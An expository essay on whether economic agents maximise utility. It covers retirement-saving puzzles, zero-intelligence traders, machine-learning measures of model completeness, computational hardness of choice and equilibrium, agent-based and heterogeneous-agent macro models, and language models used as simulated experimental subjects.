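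In one calculation, a 30-year-old earns 38,000 dollars and discounts the future exponentially by about 7% a year. Her company adds 50 cents to every dollar she saves, up to 6% of her salary. She would fail to sign up only if filling in the form cost her more than 13,835 dollars. Even for a colleague one year from retirement, the cost would have to be above 1,000 dollars. Signing up probably takes a couple of hours.

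This model predicts that automatic enrolment at the company would make almost no difference. DellaVigna adds that weak self-control alone does not explain the result, because a worker who finds it hard to do dull tasks today, but knows she will find it just as hard tomorrow, would not delay for long.

### Markets without rational traders

Predictions about markets can succeed even if predictions about individuals fail. Becker's shoppers, who spend their money at random, are the simplest case. Choi and colleagues used the same idea to simulate participants, and every simulated participant violated GARP. But the average purchases of a large group of random shoppers match those of a Cobb-Douglas consumer, so the averages obey GARP.

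This works because the shoppers' errors go in different directions and cancel out. The errors in the retirement plan didn't cancel out, because they all came from workers not getting round to signing up and so all lowered enrolment.

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that random behaviour could also produce orderly trading. They studied double auctions, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. They compared human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs, which picked their bids and asking prices at random. Buyer programs could not bid more than an item was worth to them, and seller programs could not ask for less than it cost them. Under this rule, the programs captured at least 97% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did, but they did far worse in some markets when the rule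 was removed.

A small example suggests why the rule helps so much. Suppose one buyer values an item at 10 and another values it at 6, and each bids a random amount between zero and her value. The buyer who values it more bids higher 70% of the time, so she tends to get the item even though neither buyer has a strategy.

In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random traders reach the equilibrium price only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes. Suppose every seller has a cost of 2, every buyer values the item at 10, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should push the price down to about 2. Random sellers never ask for less than 2 and usually ask for more, so the average price stays well above 2. Each buyer still eventually gets an item, so the market achieves all possible gains from trade even though the price is wrong.

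The rule against losses also makes the traders partly rational, because it requires each of them to know what the item is worth to her. That is a reasonable thing to expect of someone buying lunch, but it is harder for someone buying shares, because their value to her depends partly on what other people will pay for them later.

Gode and Sunder's result weakens Friedman's argument that repeated successful predictions are evidence for the profit-maximisation hypothesis. If random traders would have produced the same outcome, that outcome is little evidence that the real traders were maximising anything, although an economist could still predict it by assuming that they were.

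### How much better could a theory do?

Some prediction errors are unavoidable, because two people may value the same gamble differently and one person may value it differently on different days. A fair test of a theory therefore compares its accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the same information. Machine learning, which finds patterns in data without needing an economic theory, can estimate that best possible accuracy well.

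Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan used this idea in 2022 to define a model's completeness. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the formula:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

Suppose a researcher wants to predict how much people will pay for lottery tickets. If she guesses that everyone pays the average prize, her error is 10. The best possible prediction from the prizes and odds still has an error of 6. A model with an error of 7 removes 3 of the 4 points of error that the best possible prediction removes, so it is 75% complete.

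Economic models do very well on some problems by this standard. Liang reports that they are nearly complete for predicting what people will pay for lotteries with two or three outcomes and for predicting how often players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They fall far short of machine learning when people don't know the odds or are playing an unfamiliar game for the first time. In one repeated game, a well-known model of how players learn from experience was only about 30% complete. Nobody yet has a general account of which problems suit economic models.

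A model can also fit the data well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. In 2023, Fudenberg, Liang and Wayne Gao proposed a measure of restrictiveness to detect this. They generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the model to each one, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline. A model that can fit every pattern has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that fits them no better than the baseline has a restrictiveness of 1. For lotteries with two outcomes, a popular version of prospect theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.28. Its excellent fit to real choices between such lotteries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory would also have fitted many patterns nobody has observed. The theory rules out more patterns when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

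In 2021, Joshua Peterson and four colleagues used machine learning to test theories of risky choice without the formulas economists usually attach to them. Economists often assume that utility is the amount of money raised to some power, because this makes a theory easy to estimate. Peterson and colleagues instead trained a neural network, a flexible program that learns from examples, to find whatever utility function best predicted people's choices between gambles. In the version based on prospect theory, the network also learned the decision weights. This version predicted new choices slightly better than the one based on expected utility. It also did better than prospect theory with its usual formulas, so some of the errors that might be blamed on the theory came from assumptions made for convenience. Even so, Liang lists choices between gambles among the problems for which existing economic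 models predict much less well than machine learning.

Liang describes a 2024 study that compared economic and machine learning models of risky choice. The machine learning models predicted better within the setting they were trained on, but the economic models transferred better to new settings, particularly those with different lotteries. This is limited evidence from one area of economics, but it fits the realist view that a model can identify something general about behaviour while getting many details wrong.

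A model's record also depends on which tests researchers choose. The "level-1" model of games predicts that players make the best response to an opponent who moves at random, and it fitted the results of existing experiments very well. In 2019 Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to find games in which the model was likely to fail. When people played those games, the model predicted their choices poorly. Researchers can use such failures to develop new models.

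### Can utility maximisation fit anything?

Some critics think no test could show that people don't maximise utility, because economists can always invent a utility function to explain what people did. *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson, 2012) argues that experiments have refuted a different claim, that people maximise payoffs such as money. For example, people often reject small offers in the ultimatum game, although they would be richer if they accepted. Hodgson thinks such results can't refute utility maximisation, because nobody can observe utility and a defender can always add pride or fairness to it.

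Hodgson argues that no evidence can prove that a person's preferences are inconsistent, because something always changes between two choices. A diner who chooses steak over fish one day and fish over steak another may have seen a news report about mad cow disease in between. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a defender of consistency can say that the Z she rejected differed in time or setting from the Z she chose.

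He is right about the bare claim that people maximise something, but the usual reply is that economists test more than this. Gilboa and colleagues point out that GARP is testable because it assumes that the same preferences lie behind all of a person's choices. They add that expected utility can be refuted only when the modeller specifies what utility may depend on. Once researchers make these assumptions, people's choices can violate them, and about 77% of the Dutch participants broke GARP at least once.

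Hodgson could answer that those participants' tastes changed between rounds, but that is hard to believe when they answered 25 similar questions in a single session. And if tastes can change without limit from one question to the next, we can't use the theory to predict the twenty-sixth answer from the first 25.

Hodgson also argues that when economists such as Becker derive predictions from utility maximisation, the predictions come mainly from extra assumptions. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, who defend rational choice models, agree that maximisation implies very little without such assumptions. Measures of restrictiveness make this dispute more concrete by showing how much behaviour a model rules out once economists have added their assumptions. Predicting only that a shopper will maximise her utility next week rules out nothing. An economist who also predicts that she will spend 40% of her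 budget on x, whatever its price, will be wrong if she spends a different share.

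## Does it matter if the best choice is too hard to compute?

Even someone with stable tastes may fail to maximise utility, because finding the best option can take more calculation than she has time for. Suppose a shop sells 50 items, and a customer can take or leave each one. An economist can model her choice in a single line, but she has 2^50 possible baskets, or about 10^15, far too many to consider one by one.

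A large number of options doesn't by itself make a choice hard. Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend, every price is a whole number, and the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. A computer can find the best basket for every budget from 1 to 100 using only the first item, then using the first two, and so on. That takes about 5,000 small steps. To show that a problem is hard, someone has to rule out shortcuts like this one.

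### What hardness means

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

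Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. In a 2018 poll, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. The conjecture was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

*The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) showed that shopping for indivisible goods is NP-complete even for a consumer with very simple tastes. She wants gadgets that between them make calls, send texts, play music, store photos and so on. Her utility is 1 if she has every feature and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check a proposed basket by adding up the prices and ticking off the features, but no known method will always quickly find a basket that has every feature and fits her budget.

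The problem is also NP-complete for more conventional utility functions if the consumer works out her utility from a formula. If she had a list of every basket and its utility, she would only need to read down it to find the best basket she could afford. Gilboa and colleagues think the formula is psychologically more plausible, since the list for our 50-item shop would have 10^15 entries.

They give the example of John, who spends slightly over $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper and says he can't afford a car. Mary points out that a small car costs $99 a month, about what he spends on coffee and newspapers, and he buys the car. He already knew both prices, so a utility maximiser in his position would not have needed Mary. John's oversight is weak evidence that the best choice is hard to compute, because he had only two things to compare and may never have thought of comparing them.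 But it illustrates why households might copy each other, since a better way to spend money can be hard to find but easy to recognise.

Gilboa and colleagues also suggest that utility maximisation describes a graduate student living on $25,000 a year better than it describes the same person as a professor. After rent and food, the student can afford so few combinations of goods that she might consider them all.

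### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness concerns how quickly the time needed to solve the worst cases grows with their size, so a particular large case may still be manageable. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of places is NP-hard. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and by June researchers had established that no route could be even 0.01% shorter. A delivery firm could have used the route as soon as he found it, but proving that it was the shortest took the researchers until May 2004. The whole computation used the equivalent of 85 years of processing on one computer.

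Some problems are hard even when a good approximation would be enough. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Aaronson had followed for years (*Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer even slightly closer to the best than a standard method achieves.

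*Tractable Choice* (Camara 2023) defends worst-case analysis. Suppose someone has a method that solves 99% of her problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. She could sensibly stop after a minute and guess, but she would then sometimes miss the best option, which the usual definition of rationality doesn't allow. Camara concludes that people who dislike worst-case analysis should ask for a looser definition of rationality.

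He is right about the definition. An economist who only wants to forecast sales might still keep the maximising model if it predicts 99% of choices correctly, but she would need evidence that most real choices are easy to compute.

### Finding an equilibrium

In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do. In a simple penalty shoot-out, the kicker and the goalkeeper are in Nash equilibrium if each picks left or right with equal probability. In a general game with two players and 50 strategies each, much of the difficulty in finding an equilibrium is working out which strategies each player ever uses. Someone who knew the right sets of strategies could get the probabilities from a few simple equations, but each player has about 10^15 possible sets.

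John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the problem of finding one doesn't fit well with ordinary NP-hardness, which concerns questions whose answer might be no. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. In these problems a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere has to end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. Later work extended the result to games with only two players. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in PPAD, although this too is a conjecture.

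Economists often reply that players don't calculate an equilibrium but eventually reach one by learning. But if some simple way of learning reached equilibrium quickly in every game, a computer could find an equilibrium quickly by simulating the players. If the conjecture is right, that would be impossible, so players in some games will take impractically long to reach equilibrium. This isn't a problem for economists who study penalties, because computers can find an equilibrium quickly when one player's gain is the other's loss, even if there are thousands of strategies.

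### Consistent choices can be easy

In *Complexity and economics* (2011), Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reply to the claim that consumers face an impossible calculation. They point out that the hardness results assume a consumer who has to maximise a particular utility function, whereas economists claim only that her purchases fit some utility function. They prove that if her purchases fit any utility function, they also fit one that is easy to maximise in every budget set.

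To see how this is possible in a simplified case, suppose an economist records 25 trips to the 50-item shop, and the customer's purchases pass the revealed-preference tests. Leaving ties aside, the economist can rank the 25 baskets so that each one comes above any other the customer could have afforded on the trip when she bought it.

A second shopper follows a routine. She finds the highest-ranked of the 25 baskets that she can afford, then spends any money left over on other items in alphabetical order. If she has the same budgets as the first shopper, she buys the same basket as the first shopper on every trip. She is also maximising a utility function, which ranks any basket by the best of the 25 that it contains and breaks ties alphabetically. But she only has to go through a list of 25 baskets and a list of 50 items.

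So no record of purchases can refute the standard theory of the consumer on the grounds that maximising is too hard. But the theorem doesn't show that the first shopper found her best basket, or that she follows any such routine. On a 26th trip, with new prices, the alphabetical shopper might buy anchovies, which the first shopper hates.

The reply also depends on the economist not knowing what the consumer wants. If a courier firm wants the shortest route, supposing that it wants something else doesn't make its problem easier. The theorem also covers only people whose choices are consistent, and a person who can't work out what is best may choose inconsistently. This is unlikely to explain why so many of the Dutch participants broke GARP, though, since each round asked them only to divide points between two accounts.

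### Taking decisions one at a time

Under expected utility, the economist has less freedom to swap one utility function for another, because a person's choices between lotteries fix her utility function apart from its zero point and unit. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, uses this to show that limits on computation can restrict what a maximiser could want.

In one of his examples, a woman chooses one of two tickets for each kind of fruit and wins that fruit if her ticket comes up. She can eat only one before the rest spoil, so she wants the best chance of winning at least one. Suppose there are two fruits, and for each she can bet on heads or tails of the same coin. She should bet on heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees her a fruit. If she considers each fruit separately, the tickets look equally good, so she may choose heads both times and win nothing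 half the time.

With more fruits and a more complicated draw, choosing the best tickets becomes NP-hard. Camara proves this by showing that a fast way to choose tickets would also solve a puzzle that computer scientists know to be NP-hard:

1. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of conditions such as "A is on or B is off". The aim is to set the switches so that as many conditions as possible are true.
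2. Match each switch to a fruit, with one ticket for "on" and the other for "off".
3. Draw one condition at random. A ticket wins if its setting makes that condition true.
4. The woman's chance of winning at least one fruit is then the share of the conditions that her settings make true, so the best tickets solve the puzzle.

With two switches, A and B, and the four conditions "A on or B on", "A on or B off", "A off or B on" and "A off or B off", every setting makes exactly three of them true, so her best chance is 75%. With 50 switches, there are 2^50 settings.

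Some people treat their decisions as interchangeable, as an investor might if she doesn't care which share a pound comes from. Camara proved that, if P ≠ NP, such a person can always maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if her utility is a sum of separate values, one for each decision. She can then take each decision on its own, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility takes this form only if every extra pound is worth the same to her, so she can't be averse to risk. A cautious investor needs to consider whether her shares are likely to fall together, and in the worst case this makes the best choice too hard to compute. A modeller could avoid this conclusion by arguing that the investor faces only easy cases, such as portfolios of shares that she can divide as finely as she likes.

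Other decisions are not interchangeable. For example, how much sunscreen and how warm a coat someone needs depend on where she will live. She can plan her purchases for each location and then choose the location. Camara argued that, in general, people with limited time can maximise expected utility only if their decisions affect each other rarely enough for this kind of planning to work.

Camara's more general theorem relied on an assumption that is stronger than P ≠ NP and has turned out to be false. He assumed a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each condition mentions three switches and the switches must be set so that every condition is true. The hypothesis is that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches. Camara assumed that this holds even if the solver has some help prepared in advance.

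In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Aaronson gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log(n)) for n switches. Since the algorithm needs no prepared help, it also disproves Camara's version, so his proof no longer establishes the general theorem. A weaker version of the theorem, which lets slightly more decisions affect each other, might still be true. His theorem about interchangeable decisions is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP, which the new algorithm doesn't cast doubt on. For 1,000 switches, the formula still gives about 10^165 steps.

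Camara also found that people may do better by choosing inconsistently. For many goals, some fast method guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff, but no fast method whose choices fit an expected utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of it. An economist might therefore call someone irrational for using a method that serves her well. This result needs an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but the new algorithm doesn't disprove it.

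Narrow bracketing is common. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68–78% of the participants in its experiments as narrow bracketers, and only 6–13% as considering their decisions together. But people bracket narrowly even when the calculation is easy. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 example, most people preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

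There are only four combinations to compare, so computational hardness can't be the immediate cause. Perhaps people are applying a habit they need when they have hundreds of decisions to make, but this example doesn't test that.

Deciding about each group of goods separately can also be easy for a shopper even when it is hard for an economist to tell whether she does so. Preferences are separable if, roughly, someone's ranking of one group of goods doesn't depend on what she has of the others. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, proved that deciding whether a record of purchases fits such preferences is computationally hard. He thinks this is why economists routinely assume separability and almost never test it.

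### Building the limit into the model

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, searching until they find an option that is good enough. Suppose each basket a shopper examines is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and examining it takes time and effort worth 2. If she takes the first basket worth at least 80, on average she examines five and gets one worth 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 for the search. If she waits for one worth at least 95, on average she examines 20 and gets one worth 97.5, which leaves 57.5 after subtracting 40.

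Satisficing doesn't always avoid hard problems. *The complexity of choice and loss aversion* follows Simon in modelling a consumer who will accept any affordable bundle of indivisible goods above a certain value, and finds that her problem is NP-complete too. The gadget buyer, for example, would accept any basket with every feature but may be unable to find one. Simon allowed for people to lower their standards when a search goes badly, so she might decide to do without photo storage.

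In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for whole programs, which they called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on average on the same machine and in the same environment. A chess program may meet this standard by finding a fairly good move in time, but not by finding the best move after its clock has run out. The program doesn't have to work out that it is the best one, because its designer can do that.

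Finding the best program is usually very difficult, even for the designer. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, which compares a program with the best program on the original machine, but lets the first program run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people, which they call resource-rational analysis. They work out which mental strategy would make the best use of a person's limited time and capacity, then check whether people behave that way. Simon's theory alone doesn't determine what threshold the shopper who examines baskets one by one should set, but this approach gives a best threshold of 80. If she has found a basket worth exactly 80, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being better, and when it is better, the average gain is 10. Looking at it is therefore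 worth 2, which is what it costs.

Finding the best strategy may be harder than solving the original problem, so the researcher needs some reason to think that evolution or practice has found it. A researcher can also make too many choices look optimal by assuming a suitable cost of thinking. If a shopper accepts any basket worth at least 50, for example, the researcher can call this optimal by supposing that each look costs her 12.5. To test the theory, the researcher needs separate evidence about the cost or a way to change it, such as putting people under time pressure.

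### Why faster machines don't remove the limit

These limits apply to software as well as to people, because a hard problem takes too many steps for either. A computer that is a million times faster can check a million times as many baskets in the same time. But each added item doubles the number of baskets, and 2^20 is about a million, so a computer that checks every basket can handle only about 20 more items.

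Software can still do much better than people on problems of moderate size. At a billion baskets a second, a computer could check every basket in the 50-item shop in 13 days, and a clever algorithm might find the best one much sooner. A modeller therefore can't assume that a program will miss the best basket just because a person would. She also needs to know how much time the program has. A shopping program that must answer within half a second may choose a worse basket than it would if it could run for a week.

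## Has cheaper computation changed which models economists use?

In 1979 Lucas and Sargent attributed their use of linear models to the cost of computing, which has since fallen dramatically. That fall allows a test of the tractability explanation. If economists assumed maximisation only because they could solve the resulting models, they should have turned to other assumptions once they could solve other models. Gibbard and Varian stated a more general version of this prediction in 1978, and already doubted that it fitted what economists did. Since then, economists have made their models far more complicated, but they usually still assume that people maximise.

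### Simulation without maximisers

In the 1970s Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued for simulating industries on computers. They thought economists had given up a lot by using tractable models of maximising firms, which could not deal properly with the way technical progress benefits some firms and harms others. According to Cherrier, they saw freedom from the limits of pencil-and-paper methods as a major advantage of simulation.

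Other economists distrusted simulation. Stiglitz wrote in 1979 that direct analysis was likely to be less ambiguous. For example, the mark-up formula in the Dixit-Stiglitz model shows at once that a higher elasticity always means a lower mark-up. Someone who had only simulated the market at elasticities of 3 and 5 would know that the mark-ups were 50% and 25%, but would need another simulation to find the mark-up at 4.

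By the late 1990s computers were fast and cheap, yet the economist Kenneth Judd complained that journal editors were reluctant to accept numerical results as proof. One explanation, which Cherrier attributes to Kuorikoski and Lehtinen, is that economists see the computer as a way to work out what follows from a few assumptions. They therefore prefer programs that approximate solutions to familiar equations over programs that let thousands of different agents interact and record what happens.

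Agent-based models are programs in which agents interact, and Schelling's model of segregation is a famous early example. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) reviews their use as a way to relax conventional assumptions. The modeller gives each agent a rule, such as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds the target", and runs the program without requiring that it reach an equilibrium. Axtell and Farmer say that mainstream economists still don't use these models widely. They also counted the theorems and other formal propositions in January issues of the *American Economic Review*, and found 2 in 1956, 6 in 1976, 20 in 1996 and 45 in 2016. These counts are a crude measure, but they don't suggest that cheaper computing has replaced proof.

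Agent-based models have other problems. To forecast next year's economy, the modeller has to give every simulated household a starting income, job and debt, and these must add up to the national figures. She seldom has complete data on individuals, so she invents the missing details. If those details are inconsistent, the simulated economy will fluctuate at first for reasons unrelated to the real one. Many of these models also have a lot of adjustable parameters. Testing every combination of ten values for each of ten parameters would take ten billion runs.

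The blog post *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022) adds that economists' theories were already mathematical, so the formality of these models, one of their attractions, was nothing new to economists.

Even economists who build agent-based models often stay close to standard theory. Brancaccio, Gallegati and Giammetti (2021), in *Neoclassical influences in agent-based literature*, examined 90 of the most-cited economics papers on these models and found a neoclassical influence in 61% of them, though the share fell after the 2008 financial crisis. Their broad definition includes papers that allow irrational behaviour but treat the standard equilibrium as an ideal, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% of the papers have agents who maximise.

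### Replacing the maximiser in a standard model

Some researchers take a standard model and replace its rational agents with simpler ones, a method they call agentization. This tests the assumption of rationality, which economists usually keep when they check whether a result is robust.

Take the Dixit-Stiglitz firm with a unit cost of 8 and an elasticity of 5, which maximises its profit by charging 10 and selling 500 units. Now suppose the firm knows nothing about elasticities. It starts at a price of 12, changes its price by 1 at a time, and keeps a change only if its profit rises:

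| Price | Profit before set-up costs |
|---|---|
| 12 | 804 |
| 11 | 931 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 847 |

The firm lowers its price to 10, tries 9, and goes back to 10. The standard prediction holds even though the firm is not a maximiser. But suppose a hotel chain would also buy 3,000 units at any price up to 8.50. A maximiser would charge 8.50 and make about 2,063. The simpler firm never discovers this, because its profit falls when it tries 9.

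Wall and Leitner (2020), in *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research*, describe this kind of step-by-step search as typical of agent-based models. *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (2021) applies agentization to employment contracts. It rebuilds a well-known model by Bengt Holmström, in which an employer sees what a worker produces but not how hard she works, and has to design her pay accordingly. The new version gives its agents limited memories. For example, a farmer who remembers only three harvests, all ruined by hail, might expect too much hail when he sets a worker's pay for the next year.

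Wall and Leitner concede that when agentization replaces a solved equation with a simulation, it is no longer fully clear what drives the result. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) adds that economists have a well-defined way to model perfect rationality but no unique way to limit it. The choice of limit can change the result. If the firm above had changed its price by 1.75 at a time, it would have gone from 12 to 10.25 and then to 8.50, where it would have found the hotel chain.

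### Many households, all of them optimising

Macroeconomists have used cheap computing much more, to replace the single representative consumer with households that differ from one another. In *Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Shocks*, Kaplan and Violante (2018) report that economists had been building such models for nearly three decades, mainly to study subjects such as saving and inequality, but that the representative agent had remained the benchmark for studying booms and slumps. This was changing by 2025, when Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, described models with unequal households as a new paradigm for studying government policy.

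But each household usually still maximises its expected lifetime utility. In the standard version it also has rational expectations, which are demanding when households differ. Suppose Ann saves 10% of her income and Bob saves 50% of his. If each has an income of 100, they save 60 in total. If 50 moves from Bob to Ann, they save only 40, although their total income is the same. Interest rates depend on total saving, so forecasting them requires forecasting who will have the money. With 20 types of household and ten possible levels of wealth for each, there are 10^20 possible distributions.

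In his lecture *Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2024), Moll told an audience of economists that "what we're doing makes no sense". In the essay based on that lecture, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), he asks readers to imagine a home buyer who predicts mortgage rates by predicting everyone's asset holdings. He argues that if the best computers struggle with this problem, economists can't plausibly assume that households solve it.

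Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, a team that includes Moll, avoid the problem by letting households respond only to prices:

1. Each household starts with a rule that says how much to save, given its own circumstances and current prices.
2. The computer simulates the economy many times and finds the prices that result.
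3. It adjusts the rule in the direction that raises expected lifetime utility.
4. It repeats the process until further adjustments make little difference.

The method solved one model in about 75 seconds on a single graphics processor. The organisers of a project published in 2010 had dropped a model of the same kind because none of the participating teams could solve it. Better hardware explains only part of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues also made the households' problem easier. When they let households look at past prices too, the results barely changed.

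Other economists use neural networks. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (2025) trains them to satisfy all of a model's equilibrium conditions along simulated histories of the economy. One of its models has 72 age groups who divide their savings between different assets. The neural network is a way to calculate what optimising households would do, not a new theory of how households behave.

### Using machine learning to repair theories

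A machine-learning program can predict people's choices better than an economic theory does without explaining them. Liang surveys attempts to use such programs to improve theories. She and Fudenberg studied the level-1 model, which assumes that players expect their opponent to move at random. In games where a program had predicted people's moves correctly and the model had not, they noticed that people seemed to be avoiding risk. Suppose one move always pays 5, and another pays 0 or 11 depending on what the opponent does. The second pays 5.5 on average against a random opponent, so the level-1 model predicts that people will choose it, but a cautious person takes the 5. Once they allowed for caution, the model predicted as well as the program did, and it also did well on new games.

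This repair kept the maximiser and changed only her utility function. Another repair, to the model of learning that was about 30% complete, involved no maximiser. Researchers noticed that players sorted their moves into two classes. After they added whether a player had recently chosen from the same class, the model did as well as the best machine-learning program.

Economists can also use machine learning to look for a theory's failures. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan used an algorithm to search for choices that expected utility theory can't explain. The algorithm found the Allais paradox and some anomalies that nobody had documented, and experiments confirmed that people violate the theory in these cases.

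People still had to put the discoveries into words. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program that predicted from mugshots which defendants a judge would detain before trial. They used it to generate pairs of faces with different predictions, and asked members of the public what distinguished the faces in each pair. The answers helped them find that judges were more likely to release "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" defendants. This is a readable hypothesis about judges, but it doesn't explain why a heavy face should matter.

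### Simulated people

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When they tested it on people it had not been trained on, it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. But Centaur has about 70 billion adjustable numbers, and a researcher can't read someone's attitude to risk from them as she could from the exponent in a simple utility function.

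John Horton proposed in 2023 that researchers could use ordinary language models as experimental subjects, which he called *homo silicus*. They are cheap, and researchers can vary their supposed age or politics. Liang reports that their behaviour often resembles people's. In the ultimatum game, simulated players, like people, almost always accept offers of at least half the money and almost never accept offers of less than a tenth.

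In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that, on average across several games, a language model's response was more typical of humans than a randomly chosen human's response. But a program can score well on this measure without matching the range of human behaviour. Suppose 60% of people offer half the money and 40% offer a third. A program that always offers half makes the same offer as 60% of people, while a randomly chosen person's offer matches, on average, only 52% of people's offers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The program therefore scores higher than people do, although it never makes the offer that 40% of them make. The language models' responses did vary much less than people's.

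The models were also more generous than the typical person, and in another study they answered more general-knowledge questions correctly than people do. Their choices depended on the role the researchers gave them. When told to act as a mathematician, a model would accept 1 dollar out of 100 in the ultimatum game, but as a legislator it usually demanded 50.

Google DeepMind's Concordia, a software library released in 2023, lets researchers put several such characters in a simulated world, where another language model determines the results of their actions. This is agent-based modelling with a language model in place of fixed rules. It allows richer behaviour, but researchers still need evidence that the characters act like the people they represent. Liang notes that a theory's logic constrains its predictions in new situations, whereas nothing guarantees that a language model's choices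 there will be consistent with its earlier ones.

### AI systems that help to build models

Researchers have also begun to automate economists' own work. *AgentEconomist* (2026) describes a system that draws on more than 13,000 papers to turn a hunch into a simulated experiment, which it then runs and analyses. Human experts and language models judged its research ideas more novel and better grounded in the literature than those of general-purpose language models, though a novel idea can still lead to a false model.

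*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) discusses what can go wrong when AI writes economic theory. A model may be coherent and relevant but start from the wrong standard model, or contain a hidden gap in a proof. The proposed system therefore includes human approval. Systems like this could make unfamiliar models much easier to explore, but if they learn what a good model looks like from existing papers, they may instead produce more variations on familiar ones.

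Economic theory also remains necessary for simulation, even with AI. *Economic World Model* (2026) aims to reproduce how a whole economy changes as its agents act, but it still relies on structured economic models because learning those changes from data alone remains difficult.

### Why optimisation has survived

Tractability helps explain why economists relied for so long on a single representative consumer, and why they moved to models with many consumers once they could compute them. It is a poor explanation for why the consumers in those models still optimise. Axtell and Farmer point out that rules of thumb tend to be easier to compute, because they don't require finding the best choice.

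Rational expectations are even harder to explain this way. Moll shows that early supporters valued the assumption partly because it made models easy to compute and fit to data. Lucas described his task as writing a FORTRAN program that would calculate a policy's effects. But the assumption became the main obstacle to solving models with many different households, and most economists still kept it.

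Habit may be part of the reason economists have been slow to adopt agent-based models. Axtell and Farmer note that game theory took more than 40 years to become common in economics departments, although it was as mathematical as the rest of the subject. Agent-based models may just need more time too.

But Moll, who doesn't follow convention out of habit, also wants to keep optimisation. He would give up rational expectations about prices, whereas agent-based modellers usually give up optimisation and market clearing as well. He wants any replacement for rational expectations to be tractable, to fit the evidence on how people form expectations, and to meet the Lucas critique by letting those expectations change when policy does. Yang and colleagues say that their method is tractable and meets the Lucas critique but doesn't fit the evidence, and that they don't regard it as a realistic account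 of how people learn.

Economists therefore seem to have kept optimisation more out of conviction than for tractability. Many macroeconomists believe that they can't predict the effects of a new policy without knowing what people are trying to achieve. It is hard to tell how much of this belief is habit, since economists learn it as students. A good test would be whether they give up optimisation if agent-based models forecast the effects of several policy changes better than models with optimising households. Economists who keep optimisation out of conviction would then have a reason to give it up, while those who keep it out of habit would probably continue to use it.

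## Should capable artificial agents be expected to maximise utility?

Most economists who keep optimisation in their models accept that it describes people imperfectly, but a few have suggested that it might describe machines rather well. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, agreed with critics of game theory's "hyper-rational" view of human behaviour. But he thought the same view might suit software agents, which presumably have far more computing power than people.

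Computing power alone does not make an agent maximise utility, as one of Varian's own examples shows. A selling program is given the lowest price its owner will take, say 50, and accepts the first offer above it. A buyer who would pay 80 can offer 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and get the item for 51. The program could have done millions of calculations between offers, but its programmer gave it a rule that didn't use them.

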